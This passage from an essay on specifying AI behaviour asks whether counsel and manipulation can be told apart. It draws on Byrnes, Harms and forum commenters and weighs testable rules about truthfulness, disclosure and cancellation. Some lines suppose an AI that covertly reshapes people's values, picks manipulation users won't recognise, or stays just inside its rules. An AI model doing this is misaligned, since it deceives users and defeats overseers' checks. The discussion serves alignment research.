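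Barnhill's advice is the most useful for a developer. If users complain that an app makes them go through six screens to cancel, the developer can limit the number of screens without deciding whether the six were manipulative. The developer has a precise rule about cancelling, but still can't claim that the app never manipulates anyone.

### Counsel and manipulation

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has a different reason for doubt. He wanted a definition that would still work for an AI far more capable than people, and in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* he concludes that there probably isn't a useful one.

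Byrnes begins with how people ordinarily think. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the action back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated you. If you had pressed it for your own reasons, we would trace it back to your own will. Byrnes thinks this treats a person's will as uncaused, when what people want depends on their biology, their circumstances and what others tell them. The better an AI can predict how these influences shape people's decisions, the less sense it makes to ask where a decision "really" began.

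He also thinks we choose between the words "counsel" and "manipulation" partly according to whether we approve. That is why books have titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which don't mention manipulation. An AI could likewise gradually change what people value while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

Byrnes considers an AI that is indifferent to what people conclude and so would have no motive to steer them. But someone explaining a difficult, surprising idea has to care whether the listener understands it. Changing a person's beliefs can also change what she wants, so an AI that explains things well can't be wholly indifferent to the result.

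Max Harms didn't know how to define the difference between counsel and manipulation formally, so in 2024 he proposed penalising an AI for both as a stopgap. The penalty grows with the difference between what a person values after the AI acts and what she would have valued if it had done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage an AI from discussing even the history of philosophy.

Byrnes objected that ordinary facts change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that he meant only terminal values, the things someone wants for their own sake. He said an AI could change his plans by telling him that a shop was closed, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then said his criticism might have been overstated, though he still didn't know how to give such an abstract goal to the kind of AI he studies.

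The clarification makes the stopgap more practical but narrows what it covers. Irving's lie changes what Tonya believes about her partner but may not change her terminal values. The donor default doesn't have to change anyone's values either. Another commenter suggested separate rules for predictions and preferences. An AI would have to be honest about what will happen and get explicit consent before changing what someone wants. These rules would prohibit the lie but still allow Irving's threat, because it is honest and appeals to a friendship that Tonya already values.

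Other commenters thought Byrnes had given up too soon:

- One said that there are clear cases, and that influence becomes guidance or therapy when people consent to it. Another answered that many people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel that the therapist manipulated them.
- One proposed telling the AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative, and to ask about borderline cases. A critic replied that an AI with a goal of its own would look for methods that the user wouldn't recognise as manipulation.
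- One proposed asking whether a person now regards a way of changing her mind as legitimate. People refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it, because they don't trust the change it would cause. Byrnes found this helpful, but didn't think it supplied a precise definition.
- One suggested checking whether the outcome depends on the listener. A manipulator who wants everyone to love pink ponies will adapt the argument to each person until they do.

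The check on listeners is the easiest to run. A tester could have an assistant talk to 100 people, half of whom hate horses, and count how many end up wanting ponies. If 98 do, something is wrong. But a doctor who honestly explained why surgeons should wash their hands might also convince 98 out of 100, and the commenter accepted that good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same answer.

Byrnes's argument is strongest when an AI talks to someone for years and affects what they care about. It doesn't rule out telling whether Irving lied or whether an app hid a setting. We can also draw a line by convention where there is no natural one, as the law does with the age of adulthood. But his worry still applies to such lines, because a capable system with a goal of its own could learn to stay just inside them.

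### Narrower conditions

A developer could leave the word "manipulation" out of the specification and forbid particular acts instead. The rule "Never state anything that your own records contradict" would forbid Daniel's false deadline, and a checker would need only the records and the conversation. A ban on all false statements would also cover Irving's lie, but the checker would need to know the truth about Tonya's partner.

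Neither rule would catch Tom's selection of plane crashes. Cohen gives other examples of truthful manipulation. In an experiment, people who asked to go ahead of someone at a photocopier succeeded more often when they gave a reason, and "because I have to make some copies" worked as well as saying they were in a hurry. In another example, someone reporting a blunder delays saying who was responsible, knowing that the boss will suspect a particular colleague and lose his temper before he hears the right name. Every sentence in the report is true, so a program that checked sentences one at a time would find nothing wrong, but some of the boss's anger at the colleague remains.

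Amara would have learned about the delay in January if a rule had required the system to disclose its defaults. A tester could confirm that the notice appeared and ask users whether they understood it. But the explained donor default satisfies this rule and still works through inertia, and a subscription that is exhausting to cancel can satisfy it too.

A rule requiring easy reversal might say that cancelling must take no more steps than signing up, and a program could count the steps. The subscription would break this rule. But the rule would help only people who try to leave. In Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment, the default had a large effect even though changing the answer took one click. Some results also can't be reversed, such as Thomas's operation, even if he can easily cancel the next appointment.

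A system could obey all of these rules and still behave like Irving when he threatens to end the friendship. He says nothing false, he hides nothing, and Tonya can change her mind whenever she likes. A rule against threatening to withdraw affection would prohibit this, but the system could then sulk, or ask her every evening whether she was sure. A limit on repeated questions would stop the asking, but someone would still have to specify how disappointed the system may sound.
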